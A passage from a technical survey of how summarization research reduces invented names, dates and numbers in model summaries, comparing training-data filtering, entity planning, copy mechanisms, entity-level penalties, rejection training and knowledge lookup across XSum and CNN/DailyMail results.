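A second problem is that the same rule filters the training examples and identifies errors in the model's outputs. Suppose 100 training targets include 60 without errors, 30 with an error that the rule detects and 10 with an error that it misses. Filtering leaves 70 targets, and the share with undetected errors rises from 10% to 14%. A model that imitated this data perfectly would have an entity precision of 100% but would still make an error in one out of seven summaries.

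Some errors that the rule misses may come from pretraining rather than from the summaries. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) describe an article that refers to a football captain only as "Anderson". BART, fine-tuned on XSum, produced the name Gary Anderson, but the captain's first name is Steven. The researchers then put a blank before "Anderson" in the article and had a copy of BART with no training on summaries fill it in. "Gary" was the model's second-ranked prediction. Pretraining can therefore supply a wrong first name even if the fine-tuning data are clean, and Nan and colleagues' rule would miss this error because the surname matches.

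Nan and colleagues checked the rule only on ten summaries written by journalists, who rarely get a first name wrong. Models often have to guess first names, so this check can't show how common such cases are. They report no human ratings of their models' outputs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Nan and colleagues' filter more independently in *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation*. They trained BART-large on the filtered data and scored it on the unfiltered test sets with five other automatic measures. These include SummaC, which uses entailment, QAFactEval, which turns the summary into questions and checks the answers against the article, and DAE, which checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. On XSum, all five scores improved, by between 0.6 and 3.6 points. On CNN/DailyMail, three rose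 and two fell, all by less than a point. The benefit on XSum is therefore not just a product of the matching rule, but it looks much more modest on these measures than a 70% cut in unsupported names.

Li and colleagues also built their own filter from three of the five measures, including SummaC and DAE. It kept only 19.5% of XSum. Scoring the results with those three measures would repeat the problem in Nan and colleagues' study, but the other two, QAFactEval and FactCC, were not used to choose the data. QAFactEval rose from 18.5 to 20.8, and FactCC, a trained classifier, rose from 22.7 to 26.4. Holding some measures back is an easy safeguard, and it also helps readers weigh the gains against the drop in ROUGE-2 from 20.3 to 16.9.

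Other groups found that entity filtering lowers ROUGE more than Nan and colleagues reported. When Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues repeated the method on XSum, entity precision rose from 54.1% to 70.5% and a question-answering score rose from 22.5 to 26.7, but ROUGE-1 fell from 44.8 to 42.2. Their precision figures are lower than Nan and colleagues' partly because they compare the names in the summary with the names that a tagger finds in the article. The drop in ROUGE-1 is harder to interpret. It may depend on how each group trained its model, since Li and colleagues saw no loss in ROUGE-2 from the same filter.

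Part of such a loss in ROUGE only reflects faults in the references. In *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of that part by training on the roughly 52,000 XSum examples that passed an exact-match filter. ROUGE-1 fell by 4.1 points against the ordinary references, but by only 2.3 points once unsupported entities were deleted from the references. So a little under half of the drop came from omitting unsupported entities. The rest may come from having much less training data. In *CaPE* (2021), Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues attribute a similar drop, from 45.7 to 41.7, to smaller and less varied training data after a filter that kept 24.6% of XSum.

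### A model that copies names, with and without filtering

Filtering leaves the model free to write any name it likes. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, changed the model instead, so that it can copy a whole name from the input in one step. At each step, SpanCopy, their extension of PEGASUS, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and a score for every entity in the input. It also computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1, which is high when copying seems appropriate. The probabilities for the next step are

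$$p = \text{softmax}\big([(1-g)\,o_{\text{token}},\; g\,o_{\text{copy}}]\big)$$

where $o_{\text{token}}$ and $o_{\text{copy}}$ are the two lists of scores, and softmax turns the combined list into probabilities that add up to 1. The model can still spell out a name that the input lacks, so copying makes hallucination less likely without ruling it out.

Xiao and Carenini trained and tested PEGASUS and SpanCopy on full and filtered versions of four datasets. Two were the news datasets, and the other two were scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv, with the abstracts as targets. Their filter discards an example if any entity in its target has no match in the source, and its matching is much stricter than Nan and colleagues'. It finds a match for 39.9% of the entities in XSum's targets, compared with 79% under Nan and colleagues' matching, and the filter keeps 42,481 of XSum's 204,017 training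 pairs. The table gives entity precision in percent.

| Dataset | Human targets, full data | PEGASUS, full data | SpanCopy, full data | PEGASUS, filtered data | SpanCopy, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80.4 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| XSum | 39.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| PubMed | 70.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| arXiv | 39.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 68.1 | 72.1 |

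On XSum, copying added 7.0 points with filtered data but only 0.7 with the full data. SpanCopy's ROUGE-1 score was also 1.2 points above PEGASUS's on filtered XSum but 0.4 below it on the full version. The share of unsupported names can't fully explain this difference. Copying may be hard to learn from the full XSum data because 60% of the names in the targets don't appear in the input, but the arXiv targets have just as many unmatched entities, and copying added about four points there with or without the filter. XSum may therefore be a special case.

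Xiao and Carenini also tried an extra component that estimates how likely each entity in the input is to belong in the summary, much like Nan and colleagues' classification task. On filtered data, it improved the choice of entities, measured by F1 against the reference, on three of the four datasets. On the full data, it made the choice slightly worse on three of the four. They think the component ties the model too closely to the input when the references contain new names. This is some reason to doubt that Nan and colleagues' classification task would help without the filter.

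The large rise from 41.2% to 77.3% for PEGASUS on XSum may not come entirely from filtering the training data, because the test examples changed too. The filtered XSum examples average 1.9 entities per target instead of 2.7, and their articles average 483 words instead of 374, so the model has fewer names to produce and more text in which to find them. Xiao and Carenini used the filtered sets only as an easier preliminary check on SpanCopy, and they don't report how a model trained on filtered data performs on the full test set. Even on the easier examples, and with no unmatched entity in any training target, nearly a quarter of the entities that PEGASUS produced had no match in the article.

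## A stricter filter that also checks dates and numbers

Nan and colleagues checked only names, and they scored their models only on articles whose references had passed the filter. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues also rejected targets with unmatched dates or numbers. They tested their models on all of XSum's test articles, including those whose references fail the check.

The filter came out of work on FROST, a system that lists the entities it will mention before it writes the summary. The list makes it easy to find training examples with unsupported entities. Deleting unsupported entities from the list before the model writes the summary is a second way to reduce hallucination.

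### Planning the entities first

FROST's list, called an entity chain, contains the names, dates and numbers of the summary in order of appearance. One XSum example is about a teenager who received nine years in prison for stabbing a 16-year-old to death at a school in Aberdeen. The target summary gives the victim's age, the city and the length of the prison term, so its chain is "16 | Aberdeen | nine".

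Narayan, Zhao and colleagues put the chain in front of each training target. If $d$ is the article, $c$ the chain and $s$ the summary, the model learns

$$p(c, s \mid d) = p(c \mid d)\; p(s \mid c, d)$$

with the usual maximum-likelihood loss. It then writes a chain and a summary for each new article, and a program removes the chain. This doesn't make the summary faithful by itself. The chains come from the targets, so a model trained on unsupported names learns to plan them too.

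Nan and colleagues' JAENS also generates a list of entities before the summary, and it lowered ROUGE-1 on XSum by two points. FROST caused no similar drop. Plain PEGASUS, with 568 million parameters, scored 47.56. It scored 47.44 when fine-tuned to write entity chains, and the full FROST model, which was also pretrained to write them, scored 47.80. Entity F1 against the reference rose across the three models, from 53.5 to 54.6 to 55.5.

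An experiment in the appendix varied which types of entity the chain included. The table gives the results for PEGASUS on the validation data, whose references contain 31,572 entities.

| Contents of the chain | ROUGE-1 | Entity F1 | Entities produced | Also in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 47.57 | 53.99 | 29,480 | 17,103 |
| Names | 47.58 | 55.01 | 29,391 | 17,357 |
| Names and dates | 47.57 | 55.09 | 29,007 | 17,284 |
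| Names, dates and numbers | 47.36 | 55.18 | 28,779 | 17,280 |

Most of the gain in F1 comes from names. Adding dates and numbers led the model to produce 612 fewer entities but only 77 fewer correct ones. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues kept all three types, partly to have more control over dates and numbers. This experiment changed only the plan, and they didn't test a filter that checks names alone, so it is unclear whether checking dates and numbers justifies removing more examples.

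### What remains after filtering

The filter checks whether each entity in the target's entity chain appears in the article. It kept 62,700 of XSum's roughly 204,000 training examples and 3,500 of its 11,300 test examples.

Targets with no entities pass the filter automatically, so they make up a larger share of the remaining examples than of XSum as a whole. About 6% of the targets in the validation data are of this kind. If the training data have the same share, the filter keeps about 12,200 of them, which is 19% of the remaining examples. A model trained on the filtered data may therefore learn to write fewer entities, as well as to take the ones it writes from the article.

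On CNN/DailyMail, the same rule kept 203,500 of 287,000 examples and made almost no difference. PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 on the full test set went from 44.05 to 44.15 with filtering. Its entity precision was 94% with or without filtering, even on articles whose references fail the check, so the filter had little to correct.

### Results on easy and hard articles

The next table gives PEGASUS's results on XSum, with the test articles divided by whether their references pass the filter.

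| Test articles | Training data | Entity precision | Entity F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 whose references pass | Full | 80.0% | 60.88 | 44.67 |
| 3,500 whose references pass | Filtered | 88.7% | 63.47 | 44.10 |
| 7,800 whose references fail | Full | 36.1% | 50.17 | 48.85 |
| 7,800 whose references fail | Filtered | 50.1% | 40.77 | 44.72 |

Before filtering, 20% of the model's entities had no match for articles whose reference summary passed the check, compared with 64% for articles whose reference summary failed. This confirms that leaving out the failing articles, as Nan and colleagues did, makes a summariser look much more faithful than it is. Assuming the model writes about as many entities for both kinds of article, filtering raised its precision over the whole test set from about 50% to 62%.

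Filtering reduced the share of unmatched entities by 44% on the easier articles but only 22% on the harder ones, where half of the entities still had no match. Some of these are probably supported entities that the strict matching missed.

The precision figures may also come from a small sample. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues drew 50 articles from each group to assess faithfulness, but they don't make clear whether the automatic faithfulness scores cover only these articles. If they do, each figure is based on roughly 130 entities, and the gains amount to about 11 entities on the easier articles and 18 on the harder ones.

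A small sample might also explain their erratic entailment scores. On the easier articles, filtering raised PEGASUS's score from 0.613 to 0.667 but lowered FROST's from 0.589 to 0.502. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues conclude that entailment is an unreliable sign of faithfulness for these articles.

### Why a lower ROUGE score is partly intended

On the harder articles, filtering lowered ROUGE-1 by 4.1 points and entity F1 by 9.4. Part of this drop is intended, because every reference in this group contains at least one entity that the article lacks. For example, if the article contains only two of a reference's four entities, a summary that names just those two is faithful but has an F1 of 0.67, while a model that also guesses the other two correctly scores 1.

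Some of the guesses that the model stops making after filtering were right, though. Before filtering, its entity F1 on these articles was 50%, although only 36% of its entities occurred in the article. If its precision against the reference was also about 50%, at least 14% of its entities, and so at least a fifth of its unsupported ones, were in the reference but not in the article. This is a rough estimate, since the two scores may have been calculated with different ways of matching entities or on different articles. Readers are worse off without these correct details, but they couldn't have told them from the wrong guesses without checking another source.

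ROUGE depends heavily on entities in the harder articles. When Narayan, Zhao and colleagues gave FROST the reference's entity chain to write from, ROUGE-1 rose from 49.0 to 61.8 on these articles, but only from 45.1 to 50.3 on the easier ones.

The filtered model may also have become worse at choosing entities that do appear in the harder articles, because it never trained on examples like them. Its entity F1 improved on the easier articles, which suggests no general loss of skill. Settling the question for the harder articles would require scoring the model only on the supported entities in their references, a score the study does not include.

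### Invented first names and ages

Models trained on filtered data still invent details. For the BBC article *Luke Leahy*, they made up a first name for the player. The reference reports that the football club Walsall have signed Luke Leahy on a two-year contract, but the rest of the article calls him only "Leahy" and doesn't give the length of the contract.

A plausible reason is that most targets that name a person give the full name, and the filter removes those whose first name is missing from the article. The remaining training examples include many full names that the article supports, but few that show what to write when the article gives only a surname. The model can still learn that summaries use full names, and add a first name from pretraining, as BART seems to have done with Gary Anderson.

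Ages and other numbers can go wrong in the same way. For the Aberdeen killing, PEGASUS trained on the full data gave the victim's age as 15 and the killer's sentence as eight years. After training on filtered data, it changed the age to 14 but still gave the sentence as eight years. An early version of FROST, also trained on filtered data, gave the correct age but described the killer as "jailed for life". No entity filter would detect that error, because the phrase contains no name, date or number.

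### Deleting entities from the plan

After training, a program can edit the chain that FROST writes before each summary. It deletes every entity, or part of one, that the article doesn't contain, and the model then writes the summary from the edited chain. In the Aberdeen case, the version trained on the full data planned "14 | Aberdeen | nine". After the program deleted "14", the model wrote "a fellow pupil" instead of "a 14-year-old pupil", which is vaguer but correct.

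In the Leahy case, the program deleted the invented first names "Liam" and "Conor" from two models' chains, along with the number "two". If "two" referred to the length of the contract, this edit removed a correct guess.

The table compares filtering with editing the chain, using FROST for all four combinations.

| Method | Entity precision, easier articles | Entity precision, harder articles | Entity F1, harder articles | ROUGE-1, harder articles |
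|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.1% | 35.7% | 52.12 | 49.02 |
| Filtering | 80.6% | 49.1% | 39.10 | 44.28 |
| Editing | 94.3% | 74.6% | 33.68 | 44.93 |
| Both | 94.3% | 82.6% | 31.17 | 42.93 |

Editing raised entity precision much more than filtering did, with about the same loss of ROUGE, and it used all the training data. On the harder articles, combining filtering with editing raised precision eight points above editing alone. Precision stayed below 100% because the model can still write an entity that is not in its chain.

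A chain of supported entities can also lead to a false sentence. In a separate demonstration, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues replaced the chain for an article about Lord Browne, the former head of BP, with "Brent Crude | Unions". FROST then attributed his warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

Filtering works with any summariser, whereas editing needs one that plans. Planning also didn't make filtering more effective on the easier articles, where plain PEGASUS reached 88.7% after filtering and FROST, which plans, reached only 80.6%.

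### Human ratings

People read the same 50 articles from each group and rated the summaries of eight systems from 1 to 5, separately for faithfulness and overall quality. Three people rated each summary. The table gives the average ratings for six of the systems. It omits the two versions of PEGASUS with chains added only in fine-tuning, one trained on full data and the other on filtered data.

| System | Faithfulness, easier | Faithfulness, harder | Quality, easier | Quality, harder |
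|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, full data | 4.20 | 3.15 | 4.09 | 2.93 |
| PEGASUS, filtered data | 4.39 | 3.37 | 4.14 | 3.09 |
| FROST, full data | 4.13 | 3.31 | 4.11 | 2.81 |
| FROST, filtered data | 4.19 | 3.55 | 4.19 | 3.16 |
| FROST, full data and editing | 4.09 | 3.53 | 4.09 | 3.13 |
| FROST, filtered data and editing | 4.41 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 3.46 |

On the harder articles, filtering and editing together raised FROST's quality rating from 2.81 to 3.46, while ROUGE-1 fell by six points. Raters who could see the article preferred summaries that were less similar to the journalist's. This supports the view that much of the drop in ROUGE came from the model making fewer unsupported guesses.

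Editing alone and filtering alone received almost the same faithfulness ratings on these articles, 3.53 and 3.55, although editing scored 25 points higher on entity precision. Raters may have noticed errors that don't involve an unmatched entity, such as a false claim about someone the article names.

Few of these differences are statistically significant. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight systems using Tukey's test, which allows for the number of comparisons, and required $p < 0.01$. On the easier articles, no pair differed significantly in faithfulness or quality. On the harder ones, FROST with both filtering and editing beat every system on both measures except FROST with filtering alone and FROST with editing alone. These five pairs were the only ones that differed significantly. Filtering alone did not significantly improve any system.

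With so few articles, the tests could easily have missed a real effect. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, warns that the typical human study, with about 100 texts, is too small to detect small differences between models. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated the chance of detecting such differences with a different kind of rating, which measures how much of the reference's content a summary covers. For systems one or two points apart, the chance of a significant result was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500.

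Filtering raised the average faithfulness rating in all eight comparisons, which covered four versions of the model on two groups of articles. The comparisons are not independent because they share articles and training data, but the pattern fits a small benefit better than none.

### The missing comparison with a random subset

The filter removed unsupported entities from the training data, but it also removed 69% of the examples and changed the mix of the rest. To separate these effects, one would train the same model on 62,700 examples chosen at random. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues didn't do this, but other experiments suggest what it might have shown.

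Filtering lowered PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 on the full test set from 47.56 to 44.53. Most of this drop probably comes from which examples the filter kept rather than from the smaller training set. *PEGASUS* (2019), which introduced the model, reports 44.71 after fine-tuning on only the first 10,000 XSum examples, without any filtering. That model had slightly different pretraining and wrote its summaries without beam search, which usually lowers the score a little. The filtered set is six times as large, and a random set of that size should score higher than 44.71.

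Wan and Bansal's method, which repairs targets and keeps every example, had a similar effect. On XSum, it cut the share of summaries with DAE-detected errors from 59.3% to 39.0%, but it also lowered ROUGE-L from 33.0 to 31.2. Cleaner targets can therefore improve faithfulness and lower ROUGE even when the training set stays the same size.

The gain in faithfulness is harder to interpret, because a smaller training set may itself make a model more faithful. Unlike the earlier study, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) controlled for training set size in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*. They filtered XLSum, a collection of about a million BBC articles and summaries in 45 languages, keeping only the summaries that a classifier judged to be entailed by their articles. For comparison, they trained the same model on as many random examples from each language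 as the filter had kept.

| Training data | Entailment score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 64.4 | 33.7 |
| Random subset | 69.6 | 33.4 |
| Filtered subset | 72.2 | 34.0 |

Training on the random subset gained 5.2 points, two thirds of the 7.8 gained by filtering. Aharoni and colleagues trained each model only once and kept the version with the best ROUGE on the development data. When they chose by entailment score instead, the filtered model reached 76.5 and the unfiltered one 67.8, but they report no random subset there. The classifier that scored the summaries had also selected the filtered data, which favours the filtered model.

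Fine-tuning on noisy targets may gradually teach a model to add unsupported content, so shorter fine-tuning may do less harm. Aharoni and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered data had its best entailment score after 3,600 steps and its best ROUGE after 15,000. Wan and Bansal similarly found that the share of BART's XSum summaries with an error rose by eight percentage points during fine-tuning. Some of PEGASUS's improvement in entity precision, from 36% to 50% on the harder articles, could therefore have come from training on fewer examples, regardless of whether their entities were supported.

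## Clean and noisy examples mixed in known proportions

Cao and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share whose targets contain an entity missing from the article. This separates the effect of unsupported entities from the effect of having fewer training examples.

Their check had classified roughly 50,000 XSum examples as clean and 150,000 as potentially noisy. From these, they built training sets of 50,000 examples, ranging from entirely clean to entirely noisy, and one set of 100,000 noisy examples. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on these sets and tested them on all of XSum's test articles, including those whose references fail the check.

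As the training data became noisier, a smaller share of the models' entities was factual, and ROUGE rose. EntFA, a detector that Cao and colleagues built, classified each entity as factual or not. The table gives their figures for clean data, with ordinary BART for comparison.

| Model | Training data | Entities judged factual | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 50,000 clean examples | 91.81% | 40.6 |
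| PEGASUS | 50,000 clean examples | 84.79% | 45.0 |
| BART | All of XSum | 82.8% | 45.1 |

Even with clean data, about 15% of PEGASUS's entities were judged false, almost twice BART's share. Cao and colleagues suggest that PEGASUS's much larger pretraining corpus may be the reason.

This design comes close to the random-subset comparison that Narayan, Zhao and colleagues left out. Three quarters of XSum is potentially noisy, so 50,000 examples drawn at random would include about 37,500 noisy ones, which puts that mixture between the half-noisy set and the entirely noisy one. The trend therefore implies that training on clean examples produces more factual entities and a lower ROUGE score than training on the same number of random ones, so neither effect of filtering comes only from having less data.

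The experiment doesn't isolate noise completely, because clean examples differ in other ways, such as including more targets without any entities.

Correct guesses explain part of the rise in ROUGE. The BART model trained on 50,000 noisy examples produced 7,358 entities absent from the article but classified as true by EntFA. Of these, 50.5% appeared in the journalist's reference, compared with 12.7% of the entities classified as false. A developer who chooses training data by ROUGE alone would therefore tend to choose the noisier set.

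### Half of the unsupported entities were true

Cao and colleagues object to filtering because it treats all unsupported entities as errors. To find out how many are errors, they labelled the entities in 800 summaries generated by ordinary BART, searching the web when the article was not enough.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
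| Unsupported and not true | 421 | 14.8% |
| In the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

The third row may overstate the number of false entities, because it includes those that the annotators could neither confirm nor refute.

BART's expansion of "Mr Juncker" to a full name and office belongs in the second row, as does "Cardiff" in a summary about an abandoned chameleon. The article reports that a dog walker found the animal at Marl Park, and BART's summary correctly places the park in Cardiff. A lenient filter would accept "Jean-Claude Juncker" because the surname matches, but a filter that compares words would always reject "Cardiff". Comparing words also can't distinguish "Cardiff" from a false addition such as "the Waverley cafe", BART's wrong name for the site in a summary about the anniversary of a Sydney siege, because neither name appears in its source article.

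Maynez and colleagues had found far fewer true additions. In their study, over 90% of the hallucinations from BERTS2S, the best model they tested, were wrong. But they judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary count as false, and they counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed. BERTS2S was also an older model than BART.

These figures describe summaries written by models, but an entity filter acts on summaries written by journalists. Journalists' additions are presumably almost all true, which is why Maynez and colleagues didn't fact-check the human-written summaries. The filter therefore removes mostly true statements. The argument for removing them is that they teach a model to guess. This argument is strong when a summary names the town where a burglary happened and the article doesn't, but weaker when a summary adds Juncker's first name, which a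 model can learn from other articles.

### Comparing an entity's probability with and without the article

EntFA tries to separate the two kinds of addition by measuring how much the article helps a model predict the entity. Let $e$ be the entity, $c$ the rest of the summary and $S$ the article. The detector uses two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{posterior}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S)$$

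Cao and colleagues calculate the prior and posterior probabilities of an entity by blanking it out and having a model fill the gap. Pretrained BART computes the prior from the summary alone. A copy of BART that they fine-tuned to restore missing entities in XSum targets computes the posterior from both the summary and the article. In the chameleon summary, the gap in "a ___ park" could hold any city. The article quotes RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh branch of an animal charity, which should make Cardiff more likely. The article on the Sydney siege has no comparable clue to "Waverley".

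The average posterior was 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones. To classify a new entity, EntFA finds the 20 labelled entities most similar to it in prior, posterior and presence in the article, and assigns their most common label.

EntFA correctly judged whether an entity was true in 91.0% of test cases. Treating every unmatched entity as false was right in 81.3%, which is worse than calling every entity true, since 84% of the test entities were true. Removing the posterior lowers EntFA's F1 score for this task from 81.8 to 70.3, whereas removing the prior lowers it only to 80.1.

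EntFA still misses many errors. When it sorted entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it identified 56% of the false ones, and 71% of the entities it labelled false were actually false. A perfect check for support would flag every false entity in the hand-labelled data, but only 49% of the entities it flagged would be false. Compared with such a check, EntFA keeps more true but unsupported entities but also more false ones. It is likely to have trouble with plausible mistakes such as "Gary Anderson", because its posterior comes from a model trained on the same noisy targets.

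### Penalising entities instead of deleting examples

Cao and colleagues used EntFA to train BART on all of XSum without imitating every entity in it. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to numerical rewards. Each token of a target summary receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} -r & \text{if it belongs to an entity judged false} \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

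where $p$ is the probability that an ordinarily trained model gives the token, and $r$ is a penalty of 2 or 4. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the summary. A penalty on an entity therefore also discourages the words that lead up to it.

Journalists' statements are mostly true, so in practice "judged false" means that an entity remains improbable even after a model has read the article. Penalizing these entities is arguably better for training than penalizing false ones, because a model would have to guess them.

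The next table compares the penalty with ordinary training and with loss truncation, which skips the examples to which the model assigns the lowest probability. All figures except ROUGE-1 are percentages. The FactCC scores come from a follow-up by Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*.

| Training method | ROUGE-1 | Entities judged false | Unsupported but judged true | DAE | FactCC |
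|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 34.6 | 22.8 |
| Loss truncation, 30% dropped | 44.1 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 36.4 | 23.9 |
| Loss truncation, 70% dropped | 42.7 | 15.9 | 20.7 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| Penalty of 2 | 44.6 | 9.9 | 24.0 | 37.3 | 23.1 |
| Penalty of 4 | 43.0 | 7.5 | 22.4 | 40.8 | 24.0 |

The larger penalty cut the share of false entities by more than half and slightly increased the share of true additions. It also compares well with training on the 50,000 clean examples, which left 8.2% of entities false and lowered ROUGE-1 to 40.6.

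However, the follow-up used EntFA both to set the penalties and to count the false entities, much as Nan and colleagues scored their filter with its own matching rule. The follow-up acknowledges that this may explain the method's advantage on that measure. The other scores show a smaller benefit. The larger penalty beats the stronger loss truncation by two points on DAE but trails it by 1.5 on FactCC. These scores are also biased, because they test whether the source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, so they probably count "Cardiff" as an error. EntFA also correlates only weakly with people's ratings of factuality (0.18 on one set of XSum summaries and 0.27 on another), though the other automatic measures did worse.

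### Giving the model a way to decline

The follow-up argues that dropping noisy examples leaves less training data and encourages models to copy from the input. It instead gives BART an extra option, rejection, whenever the next target token belongs to an entity.

One article describes a new cancer research centre in Manchester but doesn't give the amount of its funding, which the reference summary lists as £12.8m. BART's six most probable summaries each contain a different amount, from £1.2m to £5m.

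Let $q$ be the probability of the correct token if the model does not reject, and $\rho$ the probability of rejection. The loss for that token becomes

$$L = -(1-\rho)\ln q - \alpha \ln(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0$ this is the ordinary loss. A higher $\rho$ reduces the first term but increases the second, so rejecting lowers the loss only when $-\ln q$ is greater than $\alpha$. The best value is then $\rho = 1 - \alpha/(-\ln q)$. The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$. If the model can only guess among 50 equally likely amounts, $q$ is 0.02, $-\ln q$ is about 3.9, and the best rejection probability is 0.74. For a name that it predicts with a probability of 0.9, the best rejection probability is 0.

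The model never outputs a rejection. During beam search, a second penalty steers it away from summaries in which rejection is likely. For the Manchester article, it generated a summary in which details of the centre "have been revealed" and the funding is left out.

Cao and colleagues tested what happens to true and false additions by giving this model the article and a BART summary up to a labelled entity.

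| Entity in BART's summary | Model writes the same entity | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 81.8% | 13.0% |
| Unsupported but true | 64.4% | 25.4% |
| Unsupported and not true | 17.2% | 77.6% |

The model thus separates true additions from false ones fairly well without labels marking which are true, although it rejects a quarter of the true ones. Rejection training alone raised DAE from 34.6 to 39.1 and FactCC from 22.8 to 26.1, with no change in ROUGE-1. Adding a moderate penalty during the search raised DAE to 42.6 and FactCC to 29.3 but lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.7 points. People who compared this version with ordinary BART on 150 articles judged its summary more faithful in 39.3% of cases and BART's in 23.3%.

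### Supplying the missing knowledge

Another response is to give the model the facts that the journalist relied on. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) argue that unsupported entities in targets often come from the normal use of background knowledge and are not noise. In one example, an article reports a fire at a company called Plasgran in Wimblington, and the target mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. Wikidata, a public database of facts, links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire and Plasgran to plastic recycling.

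They tested how often such links exist. In XSum, 59.9% of the places in the targets did not appear in the article, but almost a third of these were directly linked in Wikidata to something that did. Following two or three links added almost nothing. Names of people were harder to recover, with 29% in the articles and only another 8% found through Wikidata.

Adding these facts to the input had little effect. With Google's T5, location facts raised ROUGE-1 from 43.67 to 44.83, but random facts raised it to 44.59 and random words to 44.40, so little of the gain came from the facts' relevance. Articles also had an average of 790 location facts each, too many to fit in the model's input.

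Dong and colleagues had more success with a second model, FILM, which looks up facts in a stored memory. T5 writes a summary, a program blanks out its entities, and FILM fills the gaps. For the Wimblington fire, T5 had written "Oxfordshire", and FILM corrected it to "Cambridgeshire". The next table shows how often entities missing from the article matched the reference, by entity type.

| Entity type | T5 alone | After FILM |
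|---|---|---|
| Places | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| People | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Organisations | 66.8% | 50.1% |

FILM improved place entities but made person and organisation entities worse, perhaps because Wikidata covers people and organisations less well. In 288 human judgements, raters preferred the revised entity 26.7% of the time and the original 22.3%. Dong and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it is about 77 judgements against 64, and 141 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 31% of the time.

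FILM's summaries also scored lower on FactCC, 21.3 against 22.8 for T5 alone. Dong and colleagues suggest that such scores penalise summaries for using outside knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because a second reviser without access to Wikidata also scored 21.3.

A database can also contain facts that were not true when the article was published. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president when they used it, although he did not hold the office when the BBC published the XSum articles.

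### When a true addition is still a fault

All these methods accept some statements that the input doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues defend this by comparing a summariser to a good sports reporter, who uses knowledge of the game to add colour and context. They also note that different audiences need different amounts of background.

Medical researchers usually apply the stricter standard. Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, argue that faithfulness matters far more than factuality when a program summarises a patient's notes, because a clinician should be able to trace each statement to its source. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) likewise counts significant outside knowledge as unfaithful "even if true". *AgenticSum* (2026) goes further and tells its checking model to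 reject any statement that requires inference or prior medical knowledge.

A patient's notes might list metformin, a diabetes drug, but give no diagnosis. A summary that adds "type 2 diabetes" is probably right, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. A doctor reading the summary can't tell whether the diagnosis came from the notes or from a guess. The penalty method does not remove this risk. With the larger penalty, EntFA still classified about a quarter of BART's unsupported entities as false (7.5 out of 29.9 percentage points).

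Some general tests of language models also require output to be supported by the source. *HALoGEN* (2025) counts unsupported statements in summaries as hallucinations even when they are correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires models to use only a given document, and tests their recall of facts separately. This separation makes sense because a model can show knowledge by adding a true fact and still break the instruction to use only the document.

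The definition of hallucination can change which model ranks best. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label summaries by ten language models, with a "benign" category for unsupported content that is true or reasonable and that a reader would accept. They chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth, with errors in 49% of its summaries. When questionable and benign ones also counted, its error rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second place to first.

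Bao and colleagues also found that people often disagree about what is benign, so a filter meant to keep only benign additions would need a clearer definition than their annotators had. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of the definition also affects automatic judges. In that study, language models checked answers to general-knowledge questions against short reference answers. Most of the models agreed better with people's judgments of whether an answer was true when the instructions asked if it was factually correct rather than if the reference supported it. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support is often the right standard for summaries.

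## Invented people in New York Times summaries, traced to training examples

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) starts from errors in a model's summaries and searches for the training examples that caused them. Using an entity filter, by contrast, means deciding in advance what a bad training example looks like. The paper compares its search with a filter on people's names, using summaries of New York Times articles.

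### Planting errors in XSum

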